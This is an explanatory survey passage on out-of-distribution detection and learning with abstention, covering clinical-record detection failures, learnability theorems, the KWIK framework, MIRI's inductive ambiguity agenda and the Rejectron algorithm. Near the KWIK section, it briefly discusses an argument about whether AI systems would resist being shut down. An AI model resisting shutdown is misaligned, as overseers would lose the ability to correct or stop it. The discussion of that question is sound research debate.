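Detection has failed on medical records as well as photographs. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict from the first 48 hours of intensive care whether a patient would die in hospital. They used 21,139 stays at a hospital in Boston and 38,072 at other hospitals across the United States. Most of the models predicted death well, with an AUROC of about 0.84. Ulmer and colleagues then tested whether the models' uncertainty would identify patients unlike those in the training data, using methods that included temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and several kinds of ensemble.

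The researchers first corrupted patient records by multiplying one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. As the factor increased, most methods got worse at telling corrupted records from normal ones. They eventually did much worse than guessing, because the models' predictions were more confident for records with impossible values than for real ones.

Simple arithmetic may explain much of this. Suppose a model computes the probability of death from a sum of weighted features, where one feature contributes 1 and the rest add up to zero. The probability is then 0.73. Multiplying that feature by 10 raises the probability to 0.99995. Common neural networks also behave almost linearly far from their training data, so an extreme value tends to push their output towards 0 or 1. An ensemble helps only if the extreme value pushes its members in different directions.

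Two methods for estimating uncertainty did not follow this pattern, but one of them, Bayes by Backprop, predicted death poorly. Two simple models of the inputs, which do not use the outcome, also detected the corrupted records.

Ulmer and colleagues then left groups of patients out of the training data, such as patients of one sex, with a certain diagnosis, or with a planned admission. When these patients appeared in testing, none of the methods reliably recognised them, except for newborns in the Boston data, who also differed from the other patients on the largest share of features. Even the models of the inputs did little better, although they did best when the unfamiliar patients came from the other data set.

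Some of these groups may differ from the training data in ways that don't affect the prediction, so failing to flag them could be harmless. Higher confidence when someone's heart rate is 10,000 times too high is harder to justify.

### When detection can be learned

The results so far may simply mean that researchers have not yet found a good method. Learning theorists study what any method could achieve. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) treats detection as a case of learning from positive examples only, a problem that Natarajan studied in 1987. He remarked that if the distribution can be arbitrary, it is easy to force any learning algorithm into error with probability close to one.

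Fang and colleagues study a learner that trains only on examples from a familiar distribution D_in. In testing, a share α of inputs comes from a novel distribution D_out, and the learner knows neither α nor D_out. Let R_in(h) be the error rate of a rule h on familiar inputs and R_out(h) the share of novel inputs that h accepts. The total error is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

Fang and colleagues fix a set of allowed pairs of D_in and D_out. They call detection learnable for that set if some algorithm comes as close as desired to the best achievable error as its training examples increase, at a rate that holds for every allowed pair. They prove that this requires

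min over h of R_α(h) = (1 − α) · min over h of R_in(h) + α · min over h of R_out(h), for every α below 1

Strictly, each minimum is an infimum, a value that rules can approach without reaching it. The condition rules out a trade-off between the two kinds of error. A single rule must do about as well on familiar inputs as any rule could, and about as well on novel inputs as any rule could.

Overlap between the distributions creates a trade-off. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and novel ones between 1 and 3. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs and a rule that rejects everything makes none on novel inputs, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero. But half of each distribution lies between 1 and 2. If α is the fraction of inputs that are novel, accepting this region gives an error of α/2 and rejecting it gives (1 − α)/2. The best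 rule therefore accepts the region if 10% of inputs are novel but rejects it if 90% are. The training data contain no information about α, so the learner has no basis for choosing between these rules. So no useful class of rules makes detection learnable for every possible pair of distributions.

Whether detection can be learned therefore depends heavily on which novel distributions are allowed. Suppose familiar inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the learner can choose only rules of the form "accept everything below t". If novel inputs always lie above 2, then t = 1.5 separates them perfectly. If they may also lie below 0, no value of t works, because a rule that rejects −1 also rejects every familiar input. Fang and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable if and only if, for each familiar distribution,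 a single rule is close to the best both on the familiar inputs and on every novel distribution that could accompany them.

Fang and colleagues show that, for detectors built from ordinary fully connected neural networks, allowing only pairs that do not overlap solves the problem only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but so large that the result gives little reason to expect success with a training set of realistic size. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works universally.

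### Why a gap between the distributions may not help

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove a stronger result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Their learner is given α and can use any rule. It can also draw any number of examples, and that number can depend on the familiar distribution. If the distributions need only be disjoint, every such learner still has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) for some pair.

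The proof compares two worlds that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose a learner has expected error at most r for every disjoint pair.

1. In the original world, familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every novel input equals 2. The learner almost always stops after at most M examples, for some number M, and returns a set A of inputs to accept.
2. Now pick any point y between 0 and 1 and cut a gap of tiny width ε around it. In the altered world, no familiar input falls in the gap (the missing probability moves to the point 3), and every novel input equals y.
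3. With probability at least 1 − Mε, the first M examples in the original world all miss the gap. The learner then sees the same data in both worlds and returns the same set A.
4. If A contains y, the learner accepts every novel input in the altered world, for an error of at least α. To keep its expected error at or below r, it can include y with a probability of at most about r/α, and the approximation becomes exact as ε shrinks.
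5. This holds for every y, so A covers on average at most r/α of the interval. In the original world the learner therefore rejects at least 1 − r/α of the familiar inputs.

Therefore r ≥ (1 − α)(1 − r/α), which rearranges to r ≥ α(1 − α). If 10% of inputs are novel, no learner can guarantee an error below 9%, and accepting every input gives an error of 10%.

The novel inputs in this proof are contrived, since they all sit at one point in a tiny hole in the familiar data. Detection becomes possible once assumptions rule out such cases. If every novel input is more than a known distance τ from all possible familiar ones, the learner can accept exactly the inputs within τ of a training example. It then never accepts a novel input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri also obtain positive results for disjoint distributions if the density of either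 one changes across the input space no faster than a known rate.

These guarantees can require a huge amount of data. For familiar inputs of n dimensions that lie within a distance R of each other, the proof divides the space into up to (2√n · R/τ)ⁿ small cubes and requires training examples in all the important ones. With only 10 dimensions and R ten times as large as τ, the upper limit is about 10¹⁸ cubes. Real data are far less spread out than this worst case, which may be why distance in a network's feature space often works in practice.

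Even when the familiar data has a simple shape, a learner may reject most new familiar inputs. Suppose it knows that the familiar inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes. It can safely accept everything in the smallest convex region that contains its training examples. But if 99% of the familiar inputs lie on the edge of a disc, that smallest region is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so the learner will reject nearly all new inputs from the edge.

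Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have helpful properties, and because benchmark outliers are not chosen to be the worst possible ones for each detector. The theorems do not rule out a good detector for a particular purpose, but its developer must make assumptions about novel inputs, and familiar data cannot confirm those assumptions.

### The detector must also generalise

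One objection to relying on a detector is that it, too, is learned. A detector trained on the same data as a classifier can also fail on inputs unlike that data.

Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance in its feature space detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had learned features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs share most of those features. Its training didn't require it to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs.

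One reply is that detection can be easier than classification, because a detector only has to flag that an input is different. Networks trained on many kinds of pictures do learn more varied features and detect novelty better. To test the limits of this, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from novel pictures by their features, using novel examples that a real detector would not have. With ImageNet as the familiar data and similar pictures of new classes as the novel data, the classifier's AUROC was still below 0.95, even with features from a very large model trained on pictures from across the internet. A more flexible classifier might have found differences that the linear one missed. But the best practical detector did worse than the linear classifier, partly because it had no way to pick out the most useful features. Choosing those features raised the AUROC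 of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best choice for one set of novel pictures made detection worse on others.

Another possible remedy is to measure epistemic uncertainty, for instance by how much the members of an ensemble disagree. Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, while novel inputs remain as possible as before. When they fitted a classifier with a distribution over its weights to more familiar data, it became worse at detecting novel inputs. But the classifier was a single linear layer on fixed features, and enough familiar data will determine such a simple model's predictions on all inputs. A flexible network's predictions can remain undetermined far from its training data, so the result may not carry over to deep ensembles.

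Developers can also train the detector on examples of novel inputs, a method called outlier exposure. In tests by Li and colleagues, this improved detection for most sets of pictures from new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from natural photographs. In another test, they trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "none of these" label for pictures of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans under the extra label but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. The detector was therefore subject to distribution shift itself, because the extra label worked for novel objects like those in training.

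A detector could keep learning after deployment from the unlabelled inputs it receives, but *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that this data can be identical whether familiar inputs have drifted or novel ones have appeared. Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar inputs at first, and some months later flags 14.5% of all inputs. The familiar inputs may have drifted, so that more of them now look unusual. Or they may be unchanged, while 10% of all inputs are now novel and look exactly like the most unusual familiar ones (0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%). If there was no drift and the detector moves its threshold until it again flags 5% of inputs, it will catch only about a third of the novel ones. If there was drift and it leaves the threshold alone, it will flag nearly three times as many familiar inputs as intended. A person who checked some of the flagged inputs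 might be able to tell the difference. Unlabelled test data can still support guarantees about when to abstain, which is a different goal from deciding which inputs are novel.

### Novel inputs and wrong answers

A second objection is that a system may still get a novel input right, such as a photograph with a slight blue tint from a new camera. Li and colleagues observe that developers design network architectures and training methods to make predictions insensitive to such changes, so it is inconsistent to expect the same predictions to reveal them. Outlier exposure showed this conflict when it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures whose correct labels had not changed.

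Their text results also look less alarming given that SNLI, one of the two unfamiliar data sets, has the same kind of question and the same three possible answers as MultiNLI. A model that answers SNLI questions correctly should not abstain just because they came from a different data set.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, and classifiers are much less certain about these than about other familiar pictures. Using that uncertainty to distinguish multi-object pictures from pictures of new classes gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. A novelty detector that confuses the two has failed, but a selective predictor may be right to decline the multi-object pictures.

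An alarm may not justify abstaining even when a novel input guarantees a wrong answer, as an airplane does for a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog". Suppose that one in 1,000 inputs to the earlier detector is novel, and that the system is wrong on every novel input and on 2% of familiar ones, whether or not the detector flags them. The probability of an error is then 1.9% + 98.1% × 2%, or about 3.8%, after an alarm and about 2.0% without one. Under Chow's rule, the alarm changes the decision only if the penalty for abstaining is between 2.0% and 3.8% of the penalty for an error. If the penalty for abstaining is lower than that, the system should abstain on everything, and if it is higher, the system should answer even after an alarm.

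It is often unclear what counts as novel for large models trained on text and pictures from across the internet. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that the training data are frequently secret or only partly documented, which undermines detectors that need a sample of them. Such models also learn in several stages on different data, so a coding request in an odd format may resemble text from the first stage but nothing in the later stage that taught the model to follow instructions.

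Wang and colleagues propose that a system look for usable signs that it is handling an input badly, and choose its response by the kind of problem. It would run a search for a question about yesterday's news, use a calculator to multiply twenty-digit numbers, and refer some problems to a person. They argue for this design but do not test whether a system can reliably recognise the kind of problem. The first objection also applies here, because the system would have to recognise the kind of problem even when the input is unfamiliar.

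## Learning that must say "I don't know": the KWIK framework

In the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework, a learner may answer only if its data determine the answer. It need not abstain on a novel input if the training data already meet that condition. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the framework, and a longer journal version followed in 2011. A learner can meet this standard after a handful of questions for some kinds of rule, but has to ask about nearly every input for others that look just as simple.

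### The protocol

The learner starts with a class H of hypotheses, each a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and two small numbers, ε and δ. An adversary picks the true rule h* from H and keeps it secret. The problem is therefore realizable, which means that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The adversary picks any input x and shows it to the learner.
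2. The learner either predicts a value or answers "I don't know".
3. A prediction must be within ε of the true value h*(x). A single prediction outside this margin makes the whole run a failure. The learner gets no feedback on its predictions.
4. After an "I don't know", the learner observes the true value or a noisy version of it, such as the result of tossing a coin that lands heads with probability h*(x).

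The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must be at most some bound B(ε, δ), however long the run lasts. Ideally this bound grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. A learner that always abstains would exceed the bound, and one that guesses would eventually fail a run.

Two older frameworks each share some of these rules. Valiant introduced PAC learning ("probably approximately correct") in 1984, and Littlestone introduced mistake-bound learning in 1987.

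| | PAC | Mistake-bound | KWIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Independent draws from one distribution | Any sequence | Any sequence |
| When the learner sees the right answer | During an initial training period | After each mistake | After each "I don't know" |
| Wrong answers | Rare after training | A limited number, at any time | None, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| "I don't know" answers | None | None | A limited number |

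Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same bound if it guesses wherever it would have abstained. Converting a mistake-bound learner into a KWIK learner can require an enormous number of abstentions.

The KWIK framework allows any sequence of inputs, so it suits agents, whose actions affect the inputs they receive next. For the same reason, its guarantee holds under any covariate shift, but it does not hold under concept shift because the true rule must stay the same throughout the run.

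### Who starts the fights

Li, Littman and Walsh illustrate their most general method with a bar. One regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner can see who has come in and wants to predict whether a fight will break out, but doesn't know who the instigator and the peacemaker are.

The enumeration algorithm keeps a version space, the set of all hypotheses that fit the data so far. If they all make the same prediction about tonight's group, the algorithm gives that prediction. If any two disagree, it answers "I don't know", observes the outcome and deletes every hypothesis that was wrong. At least one of the two must be wrong, so each "I don't know" shrinks the version space. The true rule is never deleted, so the algorithm makes no mistakes and abstains at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses.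 El-Yaniv and Wiener used the same unanimity rule, but their limit on how often the learner abstains depended on inputs coming from one distribution.

With three patrons, Ann, Ben and Cal, there are three possible instigators and two possible peacemakers for each. That makes six hypotheses and at most five "I don't know" answers. In the table, "Cal/Ann" means that Cal is the instigator and Ann the peacemaker.

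| In the bar | Remaining hypotheses that predict a fight | Answer | Outcome | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann/Ben, Ann/Cal | I don't know | No fight | Ben/Ann, Ben/Cal, Cal/Ann, Cal/Ben |
| Ann and Ben | Ben/Cal | I don't know | No fight | Ben/Ann, Cal/Ann, Cal/Ben |
| Ben | Ben/Ann | I don't know | No fight | Cal/Ann, Cal/Ben |
| Cal | Cal/Ann, Cal/Ben | Fight | Fight | Cal/Ann, Cal/Ben |
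| Ben and Cal | Cal/Ann | I don't know | Fight | Cal/Ann |

The learner answers "I don't know" four times in this run. That is the most any sequence of evenings can produce, because the first disagreement always rules out at least two hypotheses. On the fourth evening, Cal is in the bar for the first time. A novelty detector might well flag this, but the learner correctly predicts a fight, because Cal is the instigator under both remaining hypotheses.

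A learner that only memorised the outcome for each group would have to abstain once for every possible group. With 20 patrons, that is 1,048,576 abstentions, compared with at most 379 for enumeration.

### Distances, weights and coins

A class with infinitely many hypotheses can still have a small bound. Suppose the input is a point on a map and the output is its distance to a hidden point. One observed distance puts the hidden point on a circle. A second, from another place, usually leaves two candidates where the two circles cross. A third, from a place not in line with the first two, identifies the hidden point, so three "I don't know" answers are enough. With two candidates left, the learner can already answer for every place on the line through its first two observations, because both candidates are equally far from any point on that line.

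A linear function's output is a weighted sum of d input features, with weights the learner doesn't know. Without noise, the learner can calculate the output for any input that is a linear combination of inputs it has already asked about. At most d inputs can be linearly independent of all the earlier ones, so it abstains at most d times. With noisy observations, the best bound on abstentions that Li, Littman and Walsh report grows as d³/ε⁴, apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted error. Halving ε multiplies the bound by about 16.

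A coin with an unknown bias shows the cost of noise most simply. The learner must estimate the probability of heads to within ε, and each "I don't know" gives it one toss. It needs

B(ε, δ) = (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

tosses. To be within 0.1 with 95% probability takes 185, and to be within 0.01 takes 18,445.

### How exploring agents used the flag

Li, Littman and Walsh developed KWIK for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from rewards. Their opening example has three routes between two places. Each stretch of road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with weights that the agent doesn't know. The routes cost 12, 13 and 14. An agent that starts on the route that costs 13 learns the cost of two kinds of road. If it then fits plausible weights to these data, it may estimate 14 for both of the other routes and never try them. A KWIK learner can calculate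 that one of the other routes does cost 14, but that its data don't determine the cost of the third. If it tries the third route, it finds that the cost is only 12.

Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-max algorithm (2002) already worked this way. It divides situations into known ones, where it has enough data to predict what each action will lead to, and unknown ones. It then plans as if the unknown situations gave the highest possible reward. If the plan stays among known situations, the agent's predictions are accurate and the plan is close to the best one. If the plan leads to an unknown situation, the agent collects data there. This can happen only a limited number of times, so the agent follows a clearly inferior policy for only a limited number of steps.

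Li, Littman and Walsh showed that the predictions R-max needs are a large collection of coins. With n states and m actions, there are n²m probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the number of "I don't know" answers is at most of the order of

(n²m / ε²) · ln(nm/δ)

They also showed how to combine simpler KWIK learners into learners for more structured environments, so that an agent does not have to learn every probability separately.

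An R-max agent seeks out situations it recognises as unknown. Suppose outcomes range from −100 to 10, and a robot that knows a route worth 5 points comes to an unfamiliar door. R-max plans as if the door were worth 10, so the robot opens it. A planner that assumed −100 would leave the door shut and never learn what was behind it. Both planners can use the same learner. With R-max, the warehouse cart would drive through its first amber lamp to learn the outcome.

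The KWIK bound limits the number of "I don't know" answers, but it doesn't account for the harm or effort involved in getting the true value after each one. The bar owner learns the true value at the end of the evening. R-max has to take the unknown action to learn its result, so the robot may have to fall down a staircase to learn that it is dangerous. The guarantee allows this because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state, and once the robot is broken at the foot of the stairs, no policy could do better from there.

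A teacher could supply some of this information more safely. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison combined a teacher's demonstrations with the agent's own exploration, using learners that mix the KWIK and mistake-bound rules. Later work on asking a mentor directly addresses mistakes the agent cannot undo.

### Simple rules that take a million questions

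Suppose a door opens for exactly one code of n binary digits, and the learner must predict whether each code it sees opens it. A mistake-bound learner can say "no" every time until it is wrong, and it then knows the code, so it makes at most one mistake. A KWIK learner can't say "no" to a code it hasn't seen, because that code might be the right one. In the worst case it abstains 2ⁿ − 1 times, or 1,048,575 times for a code of 20 digits.

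Conjunctions, which are rules such as "the machine starts only if switches 2, 5 and 9 are all on", have the same problem. With n switches, a mistake-bound learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but Li, Littman and Walsh note that a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times.

"No" is overwhelmingly likely to be right for any given code, but that doesn't count under the KWIK rules. The adversary chooses both the code and the order of the inputs, so the learner has no probabilities to rely on.

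### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) asked in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* how much a learner gains if it may make up to k mistakes. In the door code example, a learner allowed one mistake never needs to abstain. For any finite class H of yes-or-no rules, allowing one mistake cuts the worst-case number of abstentions from |H| − 1 to roughly the square root of |H|.

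The learner takes a vote among the hypotheses that fit the data. If the minority has fewer than √|H| members, it gives the majority's answer. Otherwise it abstains. Each abstention before the first mistake removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so at most √|H| of these occur. If the majority is wrong, only the minority remains, and the learner can switch to enumeration, which needs fewer than √|H| further abstentions. The total is at most 2√|H|. Adjusting the threshold as the class shrinks reduces this to about √(2|H|).

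With k mistakes, the bound is

(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

With 10,000 hypotheses, a learner that is allowed no mistakes can need 9,999 abstentions. Allowing one mistake reduces this to about 141 with the adjusted threshold, and allowing three reduces it to 40. If 14 mistakes are allowed, the learner can follow the majority every time and never abstain, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses.

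Voting among all the hypotheses takes too much computation when the class is very large, so Sayedi and colleagues also give faster methods for particular classes. Suppose an alarm sounds if at least one of an unknown set of switches is on. If the outcome depends on one switch that may or may not be in the set, their learner abstains and finds out whether it is. If the outcome depends on two or more such switches, the learner predicts an alarm, and if it is wrong it can rule out all of them. With n switches and M mistakes, it abstains at most n − 2M times.

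In this version of the framework, the learner sees the right answer after every prediction, not only after an "I don't know", because it needs this feedback to notice its mistakes. It must also be able to continue after a mistake, so this version is unsuitable for an action such as deleting the only copy of a database.

### When the true rule is outside the class

KWIK learners can be confidently wrong if none of their hypotheses is right. An example from Li, Littman and Walsh shows how easily this happens, although they use it to explain something else. The true output is the distance between x and 4, and the first two inputs are 2 and 8, with outputs 2 and 4. A learner that considers only straight lines finds exactly one that fits these points, so it predicts 5/3 for x = 1, where the right answer is 3. Under the KWIK protocol, this learner would never discover its error, because it sees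 the true output only when it abstains, and with only one line left it would never abstain again.

Li, Littman and Walsh avoid the problem in their example by running a second learner, which uses distances from an unknown point. The two learners disagree about x = 1, so the combined system abstains and drops the straight lines. This works only because one of the two learners had the right kind of rule. Li, Littman and Walsh leave the general case as an open problem.

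In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) dropped the KWIK framework's requirement that the learner be able to represent its environment without error.

Suppose, for example, that the class H is finite and the learner knows its best hypothesis is never off by more than D. The learner discards a hypothesis only if an observed value differs from its prediction by more than D, so the best one always survives. When all the surviving predictions lie within a range of width 2D, the learner answers with the midpoint. The midpoint is within D of the best hypothesis's prediction, which is within D of the truth, so the answer is off by at most 2D. When the range is wider, the learner abstains, and the true value must be more than D away from at least one of the two extreme predictions. Each abstention therefore still removes at least one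 hypothesis, so the learner still abstains at most |H| − 1 times. However, its answers are less accurate, and it has to know D.

Infinite classes can be much harder to learn. Szita and Szepesvári found that an efficient learner of this kind still gives an efficient reinforcement learning agent, but that learning can be substantially slower even on simple problems. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues write in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that, for a class of linear rules, the number of true values the learner has to ask for can grow exponentially with the number of features. If the true rule is linear and there is no noise, the learner needs no more true values than there are features.

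### Inductive ambiguity identification

Taylor and Yudkowsky's paper is a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. One of the agenda's eight topics is "inductive ambiguity identification". The aim is a system that detects when its training data leave the right answer to a new case badly underdetermined, and consults a person only then.

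An old story, told as a parable, illustrates the problem. The US army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. All the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and the American ones on cloudy days, so the network has learned to measure brightness. A learner that considered both tank type and brightness as possible explanations for the labels would notice that the two hypotheses disagree about an American tank in sunshine, and would ask for the label.

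Taylor and colleagues preferred KWIK to several alternatives because it makes no assumption about where inputs come from and can, under the right conditions, avoid critical errors altogether. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. They considered this guarantee insufficient where a single error could be disastrous. Conformal prediction also assumes that the order of the examples carries no information. Bayesian classifiers can become uncertain when they should, but only if they have a variable for the relevant feature, such as brightness.

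KWIK has a similar weakness. If every hypothesis in the class is a brightness threshold, the learner will output "I don't know" for pictures of intermediate brightness, but never because of the type of tank. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that known KWIK methods were efficient only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few features, and that the true rule had to be among the hypotheses. They thought significant work remained before such methods could serve highly capable systems.

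A talk published the following year, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, described an attempt to relax these conditions. The system has a prior Q, which gives a probability to every rule f that maps inputs to yes or no. The true rule comes from another distribution P, which the system doesn't know. The two must satisfy a "grain of truth" condition for some number k:

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k, for every rule f

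A rule that is likely under P can't be too unlikely under Q. Summing over rules shows that the true probability of any event is at most k times the probability the system gives it. Suppose k = 100 and the designers accept a 1% chance of a catastrophe over the system's whole period of use. The system must then choose when to act and when to ask so that its own estimate of the total chance is at most 0.01%.

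The system can have a very rich class of hypotheses, and they no longer all need to agree. But Q must still give some probability to every rule that might be true, and the designers need an upper limit on k. If k is a billion, the permitted chance of catastrophe becomes so small that the system may have to ask about nearly everything. MIRI's results, which it described as initial, suggested that a system could do well and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some settings, such as learning from a stream of labelled examples.

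### The hypothesis that always disagrees

A KWIK learner must abstain on an input if even one hypothesis that fits its data disagrees with the others about it. In a rich class, one almost always does. For example, if the class contains every possible yes-or-no rule, then for any rule that fits the data, there is another that differs only in giving the opposite answer on one unseen input. The learner must therefore abstain on every new input and can only memorise the answers it has seen. Large neural networks come close to this, because a network flexible enough to fit any labels on its training pictures and one more picture can fit either label for the extra one.

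A designer can make the class smaller, but then it is less likely to contain the true rule, and the learner may end up like the one that knew only straight lines. KWIK works best when people understand the problem well enough to write down a short list of candidate rules. That was possible for the bar, but it is much harder for a question such as whether a user would object to an action. Some later methods limit abstention in other ways, such as letting the learner see unlabelled test inputs in advance.

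One reply is that many of these dissenting hypotheses are absurd, and that experience settles far more than a rule of unanimity allows. The philosopher David Thorstad argues along these lines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026). He imagines someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake. This person has never been in such a situation, but has learned that stealing is wrong and walks away. Likewise, he argues, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, because it has learned what snakes and theft are.

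Thorstad is responding to an argument by Krakovna and Kramár about whether AI systems would resist being shut down, not to KWIK. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training, which puts no constraint on the function in situations outside training. Thorstad replies that current models don't generalise like this, though he grants that they are imperfect in unfamiliar situations. His reply also applies to KWIK, which requires all the remaining hypotheses to agree and so lets "stealing is wrong, except for albino snakes" force an abstention just as "stealing is wrong" can.

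To use this, the learner has to assign probabilities to its hypotheses. Suppose it gives "never steal" a probability of 90% and divides the other 10% equally among 1,000 rules that each allow a different exception. A learner that requires unanimity must ask about all 1,000 exceptions, unless it finds the true one sooner. A learner that asks only when the rules that disagree with its answer have a total probability above 1% never asks, because only one rule disagrees in each case, and that rule has a probability of 0.01%. If its probabilities are right, there is a 10% chance that it will get one of the 1,000 cases wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a mistake is compared with asking a question, as in Chow's rule. If a mistake is more than 10,000 times as bad as a question, the learner should ask.

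The guarantee now depends on the probabilities, and Thorstad's argument gives no way to check them in a particular case. A model can generalise well on average without any signal of when it doesn't. His example is also favourable, because most people have come across many forms of theft and kinds of property. He accepts that current training may include little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and that more of it could improve safety.

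Weighing hypotheses also doesn't help when a competing rule is just as natural. "Drive unless the lamp is red" and "drive only if the lamp is green" are equally simple, and both fit everything the warehouse cart has seen. In the tank story, brightness is if anything a simpler rule than tank type, so a learner that favours simple rules could dismiss tank type as unlikely. To avoid this, it needs a photograph of an American tank in sunshine or a Soviet one under cloud, or a reason to ask about such cases.

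## Abstaining under arbitrary distribution shift: Rejectron and SeqRejectron

A learner can find out which rival explanations matter by looking at the new inputs before it classifies them. If the new photographs include American tanks in sunshine, the tank-type rule and the brightness rule give those pictures different labels, and the learner can decline to classify them without seeing any new labels. It can also ignore rules that differ only on pictures that never turn up. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, used this idea to develop a learning framework called PQ learning and an algorithm for it called Rejectron. Their guarantees hold however much the new inputs differ from the training data, as long as the correct label for each input stays the same. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extended the method to an agent that imitates an expert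 in a changed environment.

### PQ learning

The learner receives n labelled examples with inputs from a distribution P, and n unlabelled inputs from another distribution Q. The labels follow an unknown rule f from a known class C. The learner returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it will answer, and it rejects everything outside S. PQ learning measures two quantities:

rejection rate on P = probability that x is outside S, for x drawn from P

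error rate on Q = probability that x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x), for x drawn from Q

The sum of the two must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold for every P, every Q and every f in C, and the number of examples may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

It may seem odd to limit rejections on the familiar distribution P. But if P and Q don't overlap, a learner may have to reject everything from Q, so no general limit on those rejections is possible. There is a limit that depends on the size of the shift:

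rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the distributions of a hospital's old and new patients are 0.3 apart, and the learner rejects 2% of the old patients, it rejects at most 32% of the new ones.

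The error rate on Q is the share of all new inputs that the learner answers incorrectly, so it can be much lower than the selective risk. A learner that answers only 10% of the new inputs and gets half of those wrong has an error rate of 5% but a selective risk of 50%.

### How Rejectron works

Rejectron needs a method that finds the rule in C with the fewest errors on any labelled data set. It then proceeds as follows:

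1. Fit a classifier h that makes no errors on the labelled examples.
2. Search C for a rival that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on as many of the still accepted new inputs as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new inputs, reject every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h on all the inputs that remain.

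Suppose a battery works only within a certain temperature range. In the laboratory it failed at 5 and 10 degrees, worked at 20, 24 and 30, and failed at 40 and 45. The learner chooses only among intervals and happens to choose 15 to 35 degrees. It then receives 100 temperature readings from the place where the battery will be used, with ε set to 5%.

| Temperature | New readings | h (15 to 35) | First rival (20 to 30) | Second rival (11 to 39) | Result |
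|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | Fails | Fails | Works | Predict failure |
| 17 | 10 | Works | Fails | Works | Reject |
| 20 to 30 | 60 | Works | Works | Works | Predict that it works |
| 33 | 12 | Works | Fails | Works | Reject |
| 37 | 2 | Fails | Fails | Works | Predict failure |
| 60 | 13 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Predict failure |

The first rival disagrees with h on 22 readings, so Rejectron rejects them. The best rival after that disagrees on only five of the remaining readings. This is not more than 5%, so Rejectron stops. If the battery really works from 11 to 39 degrees, the learner gets those five readings wrong.

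Rejectron also accepts the readings at 60 degrees, although they are well outside the range of the laboratory tests, because every interval that fits the training data predicts failure there.

### The guarantee

The true rule f fits the training data, so it is always among the candidate rules that Rejectron compares with h. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted new inputs, f would disagree with h on more than that share, and Rejectron could not have stopped. The learner therefore limits its errors without identifying f.

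The search for rivals limits how often Rejectron rejects familiar inputs. Every rival agrees with h on all the training inputs, so Rejectron never rejects one of them. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When n is large, a region defined by so few simple rules is very unlikely to contain a large part of P but none of the n training inputs.

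Goldwasser and colleagues express the result in terms of the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals d is 2, because no interval can include two points and leave out a third between them. With ε set to

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

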